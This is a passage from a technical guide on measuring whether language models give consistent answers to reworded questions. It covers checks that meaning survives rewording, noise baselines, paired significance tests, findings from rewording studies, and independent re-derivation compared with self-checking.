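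An added *hint* usually makes a question easier. For example, "Given that 14% of treated patients and 20% of controls relapsed, was the risk 30% lower?" supplies the results of two of the three divisions needed to answer it. The model that writes the rewordings can also introduce hints. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) gave the rewriting models each question with its answer options and the correct answer, so that they would understand what the question was testing. A model with that information may choose words that point toward the answer, even when told to change only the phrasing. It is safer to withhold the answer and check separately that the meaning hasn't changed.

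Changing the instructions can also introduce errors. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested models that judge other models' output. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent models appear to contradict themselves.

### Checking that the meaning survived

| Check | Good at | Likely to miss |
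|---|---|---|
| Human review | Context and ordinary usage | Subtle logical changes |
| Symbolic algebra | Formulas and notation | Mistakes in translating words into formulas |
| A language model as judge | Large numbers of rewordings | Mistakes it shares with the rewriter |
| Flagging what most models fail | Rewordings that change the correct answer | Changes of meaning that leave the answer alone |

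Human review is the most general check, but it is slow and reviewers disagree. When two people reviewed 30 of Thomas and Thomas's items, their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Results were better for the more ordinary questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*, where reviewers judged 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs equivalent. But if a model's answers change on only 3% of questions, a few percent of faulty rewordings could explain many of the changes.

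A symbolic algebra program can confirm that two formulas are equivalent, and Thomas and Thomas used one where they could. For the relapse claim, it could confirm that (70/500) ÷ (100/500) equals 0.7, but it could not determine whether "the treatment lowers relapse risk" means the same as that formula. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, required rewordings to keep every quantity and named entity. A simpler program can check details such as whether the numbers in two versions match, but it would wrongly reject "30 minutes" as a rewording of "half an hour" unless it could convert units.

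Researchers often check large numbers of rewordings by asking a language model whether two versions mean the same thing. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the rewordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs in its main procedure. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write the rewordings and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to judge them. Both papers also used a separate model to test whether each version entails the other, which is the criterion semantic entropy uses to group answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried a model-based check that approved every pair, then disregarded it because the validators had consulted the program that generated the rewordings.

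A similarity score, which compares numerical representations of two texts, is a weaker check. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average score of 0.93 for its reworded prompts, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but people who rated whether the same prompts asked for the same task gave them 76 out of 100. "30% lower" and "30 percentage points lower" would probably also get a high similarity score, even though they mean different things.

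### When most models fail the same rewording

Thomas and Thomas's fourth check, which doesn't require anyone to read the rewordings, flagged a rewording if at least six of the nine models answered the original correctly but failed the reworded version. If models from different companies all reject "exactly when it divides each", the rewording is probably wrong. The check caught all seven faulty connective rewordings, and removing these cut the failure rate for that type from 22% to about 11%. In a separate trial with deliberately faulty rewordings, it caught all eight that changed the correct answer but missed one that changed only the meaning.

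They then applied the method to MathCheck, a published benchmark of school math problems with 129 pairs of original and reworded questions. This time they used four models and required three to fail. The rule flagged four rewordings, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth. Converting the published percentages into counts shows how this happened:

| Model | Pairs fully correct, of 129 | After removal, of 125 |
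|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Only one pair separated each model from the next, so almost any change could have reordered them. GPT-4o had given the expected answer to three of the four flagged rewordings. If three models fail an item and one passes, removing the item under this rule can only hurt the model that passed. The new ranking is better than the old one only if the flagged items were faulty.

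At least one of the rewordings that Thomas and Thomas treat as faulty may have been sound. The original problem gave a rate of 10 per hour for 0.5 hours a day over seven days, so the answer was 35. The reworded version said 30 minutes a day, and all four models multiplied 10 × 30 × 7 to get 2,100 without converting the units. Unless the new version also dropped "per hour" from the rate, the answer was still 35 and all four models made the same mistake.

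The method can therefore discard a real weakness that the models share, because a faulty rewording would produce the same pattern of failures. Thomas and Thomas defend their threshold partly with a calculation that treats the models as independent, though they acknowledge that models' errors are correlated. In their pilot study, for example, several of the eight models accepted the false statement that two sets A and B are equal whenever their overlap is A. (A could be a smaller set inside B.) A tester who let the majority overrule the answer key would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

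Throwing out such items makes models look more robust than they are, and it removes the errors that agreement between models cannot reveal. It is better to have a person or an algebra program check each flagged rewording. Equivalent rewordings should stay in, and the tester can report results with and without doubtful cases. Unflagged items also need some checking. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck pairs, they found four flawed rewordings that the automatic rule had not flagged. One was so garbled that a strict reading gave 998 instead of 498, but the models still answered 498.

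### Collecting and scoring the answers

Each version should go to the model in a new conversation, with the same settings and any answer options in the same order. Otherwise the model may copy its earlier answer, or change it for reasons unrelated to the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recorded refusals and unreadable answers separately. On one task, 43% of Claude Sonnet's answers did not follow the required format, and counting those as changed answers would have been a serious error.

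Strict scoring can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Using a language model to grade the answers reduced the variation substantially. But grading models are also sensitive to wording, as *JudgeSense* shows, so the grading instructions should stay the same throughout the test.

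Saving the answers themselves, as well as whether they were right, also helps. If a model's answer changes from "6% lower" to "43% lower" after a rewording and both are wrong, a right-or-wrong score shows no change, even though the first answer did not survive the rewording.

Thomas and Thomas use three measures. The *semantic consistency rate* (SCR) is the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording. The *invariance gap* measures how much a model's correctness varies within one theorem: if p is the share of wordings it gets right, the gap is √(p(1 − p)), which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The *conditional inconsistency rate* (CIR) considers only the theorems a model gets right in their original wording, and is the share of those where at least one rewording makes it wrong. For a theorem with eight wordings, counting the original, they work like this:

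| Answers | SCR | Invariance gap | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight right | Pass | 0 | No flip |
| Original right, one rewording wrong | Fail | 0.33 | Flip |
| Original wrong, seven rewordings right | Fail | 0.33 | Not counted |
| All eight wrong | Fail | 0 | Not counted |

### Separating sensitivity from accuracy

SCR ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. This gap may reflect differences in accuracy rather than sensitivity to wording, because a less accurate model will score lower even if wording has no special effect on it. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each of six wordings gets all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

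The same calculation explains most of the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek. Haiku was right on 86% of all items and DeepSeek on 96.4%. If errors were independent, they would get all six wordings of a theorem right 40% and 80% of the time. Thomas and Thomas confirmed this by shuffling each model's right and wrong marks among the items 10,000 times. The spread between models was 40 points in the shuffled data, compared with 32 points in the real data. Real SCRs were on average about nine points higher than shuffled ones because a model that fails one wording of a theorem tends to fail others. Its failures are therefore concentrated in fewer theorems, leaving more with none.

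CIR deals with part of this problem by leaving out theorems that a model gets wrong in the original wording. A model that gets 90% of the theorems right and never changes its answer has about the same SCR as one that gets 98% right but flips on 8% of those. Their CIRs are 0% and 8%. For the fairest comparison, Thomas and Thomas used the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek flipped on two of them (5%) and Haiku on 18 (42%), with the other models in between. On the 103-theorem edition, the rates were 10% and 42%. They call that edition independent, but it includes the first 50 theorems, so it is only partly a replication.

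Accuracy still affects CIR after conditioning. The model that is independently right on 90% of wordings has a 41% chance of getting at least one of five rewordings wrong, even after it answers the original correctly. CIR therefore rises with the number of rewordings, and models are comparable only if they all face the same ones. CIR's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.57, and the full *FormInv* paper states that more accurate models flip less, although its conference abstract calls CIR "largely orthogonal to accuracy".

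Since every original theorem was true, a model could have scored perfectly by always answering "true". To check for this, Thomas and Thomas made a subtly false version of each of the 50 theorems and reworded those as well. Claude Sonnet was right in every wording on 86% of the false statements and 74% of the true ones. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 82% and 50%. Rewording led both models to reject true statements more often than to accept false ones.

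CIR measures how often right answers survive rewording, which is only half of the likelihood ratio needed to judge a claim. On the 43 shared theorems, right answers survived 95% of the time for DeepSeek and 58% of the time for Haiku. To measure how often wrong answers survive, a tester also needs enough questions that the model got wrong in the original wording.

### Measuring the noise baseline

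Suppose a model's answers change 11% of the time after a rewording. If they also change 8% of the time when the tester sends the same question twice, rewording accounts for only about three percentage points of the 11%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built this comparison into their design. They gave each of 25 models the same item four times, twice under one set of instructions and twice under another. On judging whether statements were factually correct, two of the models looked about equally sensitive until one takes the baseline into account:

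| Model | Changed, same wording | Changed, reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 11.2% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 10.4% | 10.0 points |

DeepSeek's two points could easily be chance. Gemini's ten could not.

Subtracting the baseline tends to understate the effect of wording on a noisy model. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. Two answers to the first wording will differ 18% of the time and two answers to the second 48%, so the baseline is their average, 33%. One answer from each wording will differ 42% of the time. Subtracting the baseline leaves nine points, although rewording changed the chance of a "yes" by 30 points. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the difference when a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on identical questions. They saw this problem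 when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly. Its answers became less stable overall, but the measured effect of wording on ratings of coherence fell from 21 points to 12.

Running the model at temperature 0 usually lowers the baseline. Thomas and Thomas found almost no variation when they repeated the original theorems this way. They also sampled each item eight times at temperature 0.7 to see whether the flips were systematic or just close calls. Nearly all of Claude Haiku's flips were systematic. It flipped on 37.5% of the theorems it knew, and on 35.4% it was wrong in at least six of the eight samples for at least one rewording.

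To test whether one particular change matters, a tester needs to compare it with ordinary rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. In their main experiments, they matched the two kinds of edit by the share of tokens changed, since longer edits may have larger effects. A tester would need the same comparison to show that a model has trouble with the passive voice, for example, rather than with rewording in general.

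### Testing for significance

Because the same claims appear in both wordings, the right statistical test compares them in pairs. McNemar's test does this for two wordings. Here are some invented results for 200 claims:

| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: right** | 130 | 18 |
| **Original: wrong** | 6 | 46 |

Rewording lowered the score from 148 to 136 out of 200, or from 74% to 68%. McNemar's test uses only the 24 claims whose result changed, of which 18 got worse and 6 improved. If rewording made the questions neither harder nor easier, these changes should go either way about equally often, like coin tosses. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. An exact binomial test gives 0.023 and is safer when there are few changes. Treating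 the two scores as coming from different sets of claims would give a p-value of about 0.19 and miss the effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, uses the exact version of McNemar's test for these reasons.

For three or more wordings, Cochran's Q extends the same idea. Let k be the number of wordings, C the number of claims answered correctly under each wording and R the number of wordings answered correctly for each claim. Then

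Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(C − mean of C)² / ΣR(k − R).

The numerator of Q measures how much the wordings' scores differ, and the denominator counts only claims with mixed results, meaning those the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. Suppose a model gets 154, 146 and 132 of 200 claims right under three wordings, with mixed results on 40 claims. The mean score is 144, so the numerator is 6 × (100 + 4 + 144) = 1,488. Each mixed claim adds 2 to the denominator, for a total of 80. Q is therefore 18.6, and a value at least this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the wordings were equally hard. McNemar's test can then compare pairs of wordings, with a correction for running several tests.

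Both tests check whether some wordings are *harder* than others, not whether answers are unstable. If 12 claims had gone from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though 24 answers had changed. To test for instability, one can instead apply McNemar's test to whether each claim's answer changed on repetition and whether it changed on rewording. At the earlier rates of 8% and 11%, 16 of 200 answers change on repetition and 22 on rewording. If eight claims are in both groups, the p-value is about 0.20. With 1,000 claims and the same proportions, it is about 0.004.

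An effect can have a small p-value and still be unimportant. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that two wordings almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so a large enough sample will nearly always show a difference. They chose two percentage points as the smallest effect worth caring about, but admit they did not set this threshold before seeing any results, as a tester ideally would.

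### How many rewordings to use

The more rewordings a tester tries, the more likely it is that one of them changes the answer. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows this with Llama-2-70B-chat, by taking the model's lowest and highest scores on each question across different numbers of wordings:

| Wordings | Average lowest score | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
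| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 54.1 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The tester should fix the number of rewordings in advance and report it, because "survived every rewording" means little without it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) stopped at five rewordings, when new answers were still appearing. Researchers in another study chose ten because adding more changed little. The majority answer is a steadier measure and tends to settle at around ten rewordings.

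When comparing models, adding claims usually helps more than adding rewordings. Thomas and Thomas estimate that 50 theorems determine a model's SCR to within about 12 percentage points, and 200 to within 6. Results for a single theorem are much less certain. By their most cautious calculation, the share a model gets right over seven rewordings could be off by as much as 51 points in either direction, and reducing that to 20 would take 46 rewordings. Someone testing a single claim has no other claims to average over, so a few rewordings can show that the answer is unstable but cannot measure precisely how stable it is.

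## What rewording experiments have found

Researchers began measuring consistency under rewording before chatbots were common. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns expressing 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The model fills in a blank in each pattern. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes a consistent model as one that gives the same answer in every pattern for the same relation and subject. The test uses relations with only one correct answer, so two different answers cannot both be right. Three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, were generally inconsistent, and RoBERTa and ALBERT did worse than BERT even though they beat it on other tasks. Extra training for consistency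 also helped the models recall correct facts. In later experiments, consistency and correctness often did not go together.

### Stable scores, changing answers

The shuffled medical questions described in the first section come from a larger study, in which Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where several versions of a prompt produce about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Their main measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions on which a model gives more than one answer across all the versions. The ranges below cover all 16 models:

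| Benchmark | What changed | Versions | Accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six worked examples | 50 | 20–39% | 0.7–1.3 points | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | Wording | 10 | 30–53% | 0.8–1.5 points | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT (medicine) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 28–40% | 0.2–1.4 points | 31–70% |

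Ten of the 16 models changed their answers to more than half of the questions on Med-HALT. The standard deviation of accuracy was below half a point for seven of the models and never above 1.4 points.

The errors on TruthfulQA were mostly consistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The errors on Med-HALT were much less consistent, especially for numerical answers. The same model gave 1, 2, 3 and 4 on different tries when asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth.

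Ganesh and colleagues attribute this contrast to the questions, since TruthfulQA was deliberately built around popular myths. But they also changed the prompts in different ways. On TruthfulQA they only reordered the examples before the question, which may be a milder change than moving the answer options. Of the three benchmarks in the table, they tested rewording only on Wiki-FACTOR, and they did not check whether the automatic paraphrases kept the same meaning.

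The models are also old and mostly weak, ranging from GPT-J, released in 2021, to the first Llama 3 models of 2024. On a set of true-or-false statements, six of the older models scored close to chance and changed their answer to every question when the worked examples changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct was 93% accurate and changed its answer on 13% of the statements. Current models would probably change fewer answers. But a weak model's answers can be stable without being accurate. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark with two possible verdicts, Bloom-7.1B changed its answer on only 0.6% of claims and was right 50% of the time, probably because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict.

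The TruthfulQA results for Llama3-8B-Instruct show that a pass, meaning the same answer to all 50 versions of a question, was at most weak evidence that the answer was right. The model passed on 83% of the questions, but its average accuracy was 39%, so it can have been right every time on at most 39% of them and must have repeated the same wrong answer on at least 44%. Since 61% of its answers were wrong overall, at least 72% of its wrong answers passed (44 out of 61). Even if every right answer passed too, right answers would be at most 1.4 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (the likelihood ratio). The same calculation for the Wiki-FACTOR paraphrases gives an upper limit of 5.6, which is too high to settle whether a pass there was informative.

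Rewording can have a different effect when a model searches for documents before answering, because new wording can change what the search finds. In one Wiki-FACTOR example, Llama3-8B-Instruct usually chose a passage saying that a bar owner retired in 1992. With retrieval from Wikipedia, some paraphrases brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model answered correctly. Its answers became less consistent only because some of them were now right.

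### Errors that some rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording to sort errors into types. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answer short factual questions from memory, then asked each question again in 30 rewordings, combined with several versions of the instructions and five sampling settings. If the original answer was not correct, the question received one of three labels:

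| Label | Answers across all versions |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one is correct |
| Expressed uncertainty | None is correct, and at least one expresses doubt or declines to answer |
| Confabulation | All are wrong, and none expresses doubt |

The last term is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. The new sense covers wrong answers that change with every rewording as well as wrong answers that stay the same.

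Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from the 30 rewordings to find out how many the labels require, and compared the results with those from the full set. Agreement, corrected for chance, reached about 0.8 at around ten rewordings, and they recommend ten as a default. More rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so any count of confabulations is an upper limit.

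Even ten rewordings can miss a model's correct answers. Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly for 17% of its rewordings and Llama for 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A random ten of the 30 would miss all five of Gemma's correct answers 11% of the time and all four of Llama's 18% of the time.

The researchers then applied 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting false answers, showing them only the original questions. The table gives averages for the seven detectors that rely on some measure of uncertainty. "Corrected" means the share of detected errors that became right answers:

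| Label | Missed | Corrected | Missed, labels with "I don't know" allowed | Corrected, labels with "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Semantic illusion | 36% | 30% | 36% | 30% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

The labels in the last two columns come from a procedure that also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors missed varied widely across methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the differences in detection are fairly uncertain. The difference in correction is much clearer, since methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations and other kinds corrected almost none. Among the uncertainty signals, a model's internal states were the best guide to confabulations and its stated doubts were the worst. Tan and colleagues found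 a similar advantage for internal states on self-consistent errors.

Adding a sentence that allowed "I don't know" also reduced confabulations from 36% to 4% of the errors and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. These figures may overstate how often the models admitted they didn't know, because a single expression of doubt in any version is enough to change the label. A model could have answered confidently almost every time and still have been counted as expressing uncertainty.

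### Whether one right answer shows knowledge

Kim and colleagues treat a correct answer under any rewording as evidence that the model can access the relevant knowledge, but a correct answer could also be luck. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting at least one answer right in ten tries (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so under this rule they would appear to know the answers to almost all the questions.

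The study has some protection against lucky guesses, because its questions have no answer options for a model to pick at random. The researchers also measured how much each rewording raised the probability of the correct answer, and found an average change near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence that the rewordings did not contain hints, but a model could still have guessed correctly without one.

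A model can also guess from a short list of its own. If it has narrowed the composer of a piece to eight equally likely names, it will be right 12.5% of the time, close to Llama's median of 13%. With six names, it would be right 17% of the time, the same as Gemma's median. With eight names, it has a 74% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent tries and a 98% chance in 30. Such a model can rule out most composers but can't identify the one who wrote the piece.

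The labels set no minimum number of correct answers, so they cannot distinguish this model from one that has learned the answer but gets it wrong under some wordings. A stricter rule could require the correct answer to appear more often than any single wrong answer. Researchers could also include questions whose answers the model could not have learned, such as who won a sports match played after its training, and count how often luck alone produces a semantic illusion.

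The correction results offer some support for the knowledge explanation, because the methods did not use the rewordings. But guessing would produce a similar gap. Any method that makes a model answer again will sometimes produce the right answer to a question the model gets right on one try in seven, but almost never to one it always gets wrong. The methods corrected 30% of semantic illusions, about twice the median rate under rewording, so they may have done more than give the model another try. This is uncertain because the average rate could be well above the median. The labels are better supported as a description of which errors a second attempt might fix than as a measure of what a model knows.

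### Rewording whole benchmarks

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports the largest of these experiments, which covers 34 models and 52,966 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. (The paper's text gives the total as 53,966, but its counts for the six benchmarks add up to 52,966.) GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each question, except for 31 that it refused to reword. The researchers kept the answer options in the same order and always took the model's most probable answer, so neither option order nor random sampling should explain changes in the answers.

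On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They rarely gave three different answers and almost never four. Most models also scored lower on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one improved. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the first and last rewordings, although these averages may not cover exactly the same questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark.

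The researchers suspect that models had seen some of the original questions during training and partly memorized them. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, which fits that explanation, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. Faulty rewordings would also lower accuracy. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted from 33% to 92% of machine-written paraphrases, depending on the type of change and the model that made it. They rejected some for sounding unrealistic, so not every rejected paraphrase had changed the meaning.

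No human checked the rewordings in the benchmark study. Its evidence for their quality is that the number of different answers rises steadily as more rewordings are added. But adding an answer can never lower that number, and rewordings that changed the meaning would also raise it.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, which the researchers could not fully explain. One possible reason is that some small models chose the same option number whatever the question, which would make them perfectly consistent but, with four options, right only about a quarter of the time. In the researchers' accuracy table, six of the small models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as they would if they answered this way.

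Choi built RoParQ by keeping only questions on which a judge model's confidence varied between rewordings. This makes it useful for comparing models on difficult cases, but answers will probably change more often on these questions than on ordinary ones. RoParQ's robustness score is based on the standard deviation of accuracy across rewordings, so it can miss changes in individual answers that cancel out, as they did on Med-HALT.

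### A flaw in the models or in the scoring

Some of the sensitivity to rewording in these experiments comes from how researchers score the answers. The usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. *Flaw or Artifact?* reports that under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the written answers instead, accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. This change also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, an automatic scorer that could recognize equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

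This objection applies to much of the evidence above. Ganesh and colleagues mostly chose answers by comparing probabilities, and the benchmark study took the single most probable token as the answer. With either method, a change in how a model phrases its answer could look like a change in the answer itself.

But the human ratings in *Flaw or Artifact?* show that individual answers did change. Raters judged the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, using one model per benchmark:

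| Benchmark | Questions either right on all 12 templates or wrong on all 12 |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

The paper's conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness reasonably describes the overall scores, but on 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. That figure excludes switches from one wrong answer to another, and the templates changed only the instructions and answer format, not the question itself. Better scoring therefore removes the large swings in accuracy, but it doesn't make individual answers reliable, and those are what matter to someone testing a single claim.

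Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the two effects separately. They had eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and return the result in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. The results for four of the models were:

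| Model | Readable JSON, original wording | Readable JSON, worst rewording | Same category after rewording | Same category in three runs of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 94–95% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 15% | 83–94% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 91–93% | 95% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38% | 14% | 20–35% | 34% |

Under one rewording, Qwen still labeled a golf article "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list, so a program could not read the output. A scorer that rejected unreadable output would have counted this as a classification failure. Olmo's low agreement also seems to be mainly a formatting problem, since its results were about as inconsistent when the instructions stayed the same. Rewording still had some effect beyond formatting, since Qwen's category changed on 5% to 6% of articles with reworded instructions, but on only 2% across all three runs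 of the original ones. Sorting news is also an easy task, and answers to harder questions could change more.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found an even larger formatting problem. They tested five small models from 2025 at temperature 0 on 150 requests, each in its original form and five variants. When the original asked for a bare label or choice, only about 22% of responses to the variants contained the correct label. The other 78% drifted away from the permitted answers, often into conversational prose. Because the two figures add up to 100%, the 78% may also include responses that gave a permitted but wrong label. In this experiment, the type of task predicted the problem better than the choice of model did.

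Kang, Baek and colleagues found in *When Format Changes Meaning* that minor formatting changes altered the predictions of even a larger model, GPT-4o. They also looked inside models and traced the changed predictions to unstable internal representations of equivalent inputs. This instability arises before the answer is scored, so scoring errors cannot explain all of the changes.

### What a failure or a pass leaves open

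Suppose a model answers "30% lower" to one wording of the relapse question and "6% lower" to another. If both wordings mean the same thing and the scoring is sound, at least one answer is wrong, but you can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Taking the most common answer across rewordings may not help. In Kim and colleagues' data, the median semantic illusion had a correct answer under only four or five of 30 rewordings, so the most common answer could easily be wrong. They could identify the correct answers because they had an answer key. Without one, a disagreement is mainly a reason to look the answer up or work it out again.

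The labels also imply that at most about 38% of the wrong answers survived every version, including the changes to instructions and sampling settings. The other 62% or so were labelled semantic illusions, a label that requires the model to have changed its answer at least once. But the labels do not cover answers that were right in the original wording, and a likelihood ratio also needs the rate at which right answers survive. Thomas and Thomas measured that rate on different models and questions, so one cannot combine the two results.

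A model that always subtracts one risk from the other would still pass a rewording test by answering "6% lower" each time. Finding that error requires a separate calculation from the patient counts.

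## How to set up an independent re-derivation

A second calculation from the patient counts can expose the "6% lower" error, but only if whoever does it is free to reach a different result. Two attempts can agree on a false answer because one saw the other's answer, both used the same faulty table, or both read the same ambiguous question. Setting up a re-derivation mostly means deciding which of these influences to remove and making sure they are gone.

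### Re-deriving compared with checking

A checker who reads an answer looking for errors has little reason to think of another approach if each step follows from the one before. A re-deriver works without seeing those steps and may reach an answer that did not come up in the first attempt.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared re-derivation with inspection. Its system writes finance and law questions from public documents using agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One agent prepares a reference answer from quoted evidence, another derives the same results from that evidence without seeing the answer, and a third compares them. This procedure had exposed 133 defects in reference answers. Chen and colleagues then gave the defective answers and the evidence to an inspector with the same computing budget as the re-deriver,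 and afterwards to a second inspector that also read the first one's report. The inspectors identified 57% of the defects, partly identified 11% and missed 32%.

They caught most of the numerical errors and gaps in the evidence. But they missed 16 of the 28 defects where the answer was consistent but the evidence also supported a different reasonable answer, and 7 of the 12 conclusions that went further than the evidence. The first section's argument that relapses fell from 100 to 70 is persuasive in the same way.

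This comparison favors re-derivation because it includes only defects that re-derivation had found. A fairer comparison uses 50 finance tasks that a model wrote in a single pass, 16 of which had defective reference answers. A review with access to the answers found 12 of the 16, and re-derivation found the other four. Using both methods is therefore better when resources allow.

Checking has the advantage when a wrong answer would fail a simple test. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, give the example of an equation, where one can substitute the proposed solution. To confirm that x = 3 solves x³ + 2x = 33, one only has to add 27 and 6. Finding the solution takes longer and offers more chances to slip. Seeing the 3 in advance does no harm either, because the sum comes out the same whatever the checker expects. (Substitution does not show that there are no other solutions.)

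Re-derivation also works poorly when the re-deriver often fails. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got every part right on 68% of the problems. As a re-deriver, it would miss at least one part on about a third of the problems even if every reference answer were correct, so a mismatch would be weak evidence about which answer was wrong.

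Some systems mix the two approaches. In *Solver Agent*, Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe software for physics calculations in which separate reviewers check a main agent's work. One kind of reviewer sees only a single claim and the earlier entries it depends on. It restates the claim, checks that those entries support it and, where feasible, derives it by another route. If it rejects the claim, the main agent has to correct it and redo whatever relied on it. This setup hides much of the original argument from the reviewer, but the reviewer still sees the expected result, and the main agent chooses which steps to submit. Another reviewer reads the whole record before the system releases an answer. Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers are not fully independent. Asking for the result before revealing the claim would make the single-claim review blind.

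### When a model checks its own answers

Jin and colleagues tested self-checking with six small open models that read both images and text. They collected the models' wrong answers to questions from five medical image datasets and had all six models judge each one. Each judgment took place in a new conversation that did not reveal which model had written the answer. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 judgments was a mistake.

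Jin and colleagues found that each model was more likely to accept its own errors than errors by other models, even after accounting for how readily each model accepts answers and how believable each model's errors are. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. For example, a model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

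A model might simply prefer its own answers, right or wrong. To test this, the researchers had the models judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models favored their own in both cases, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. Measured in odds, as in the main experiment, this difference was not statistically significant for any of the six models individually. A general preference may therefore explain much of the effect, and the experiments do not establish where that preference comes from.

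Hiding the answer and asking the same model to solve the problem again did not help much. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the new attempt corrected 8%. In 76% of cases it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it, and the rest were different errors or unresolved. Jin and colleagues also used these new attempts as a test, accepting an answer if the new one matched it. One can calculate likelihood ratios from their averages across the models and datasets:

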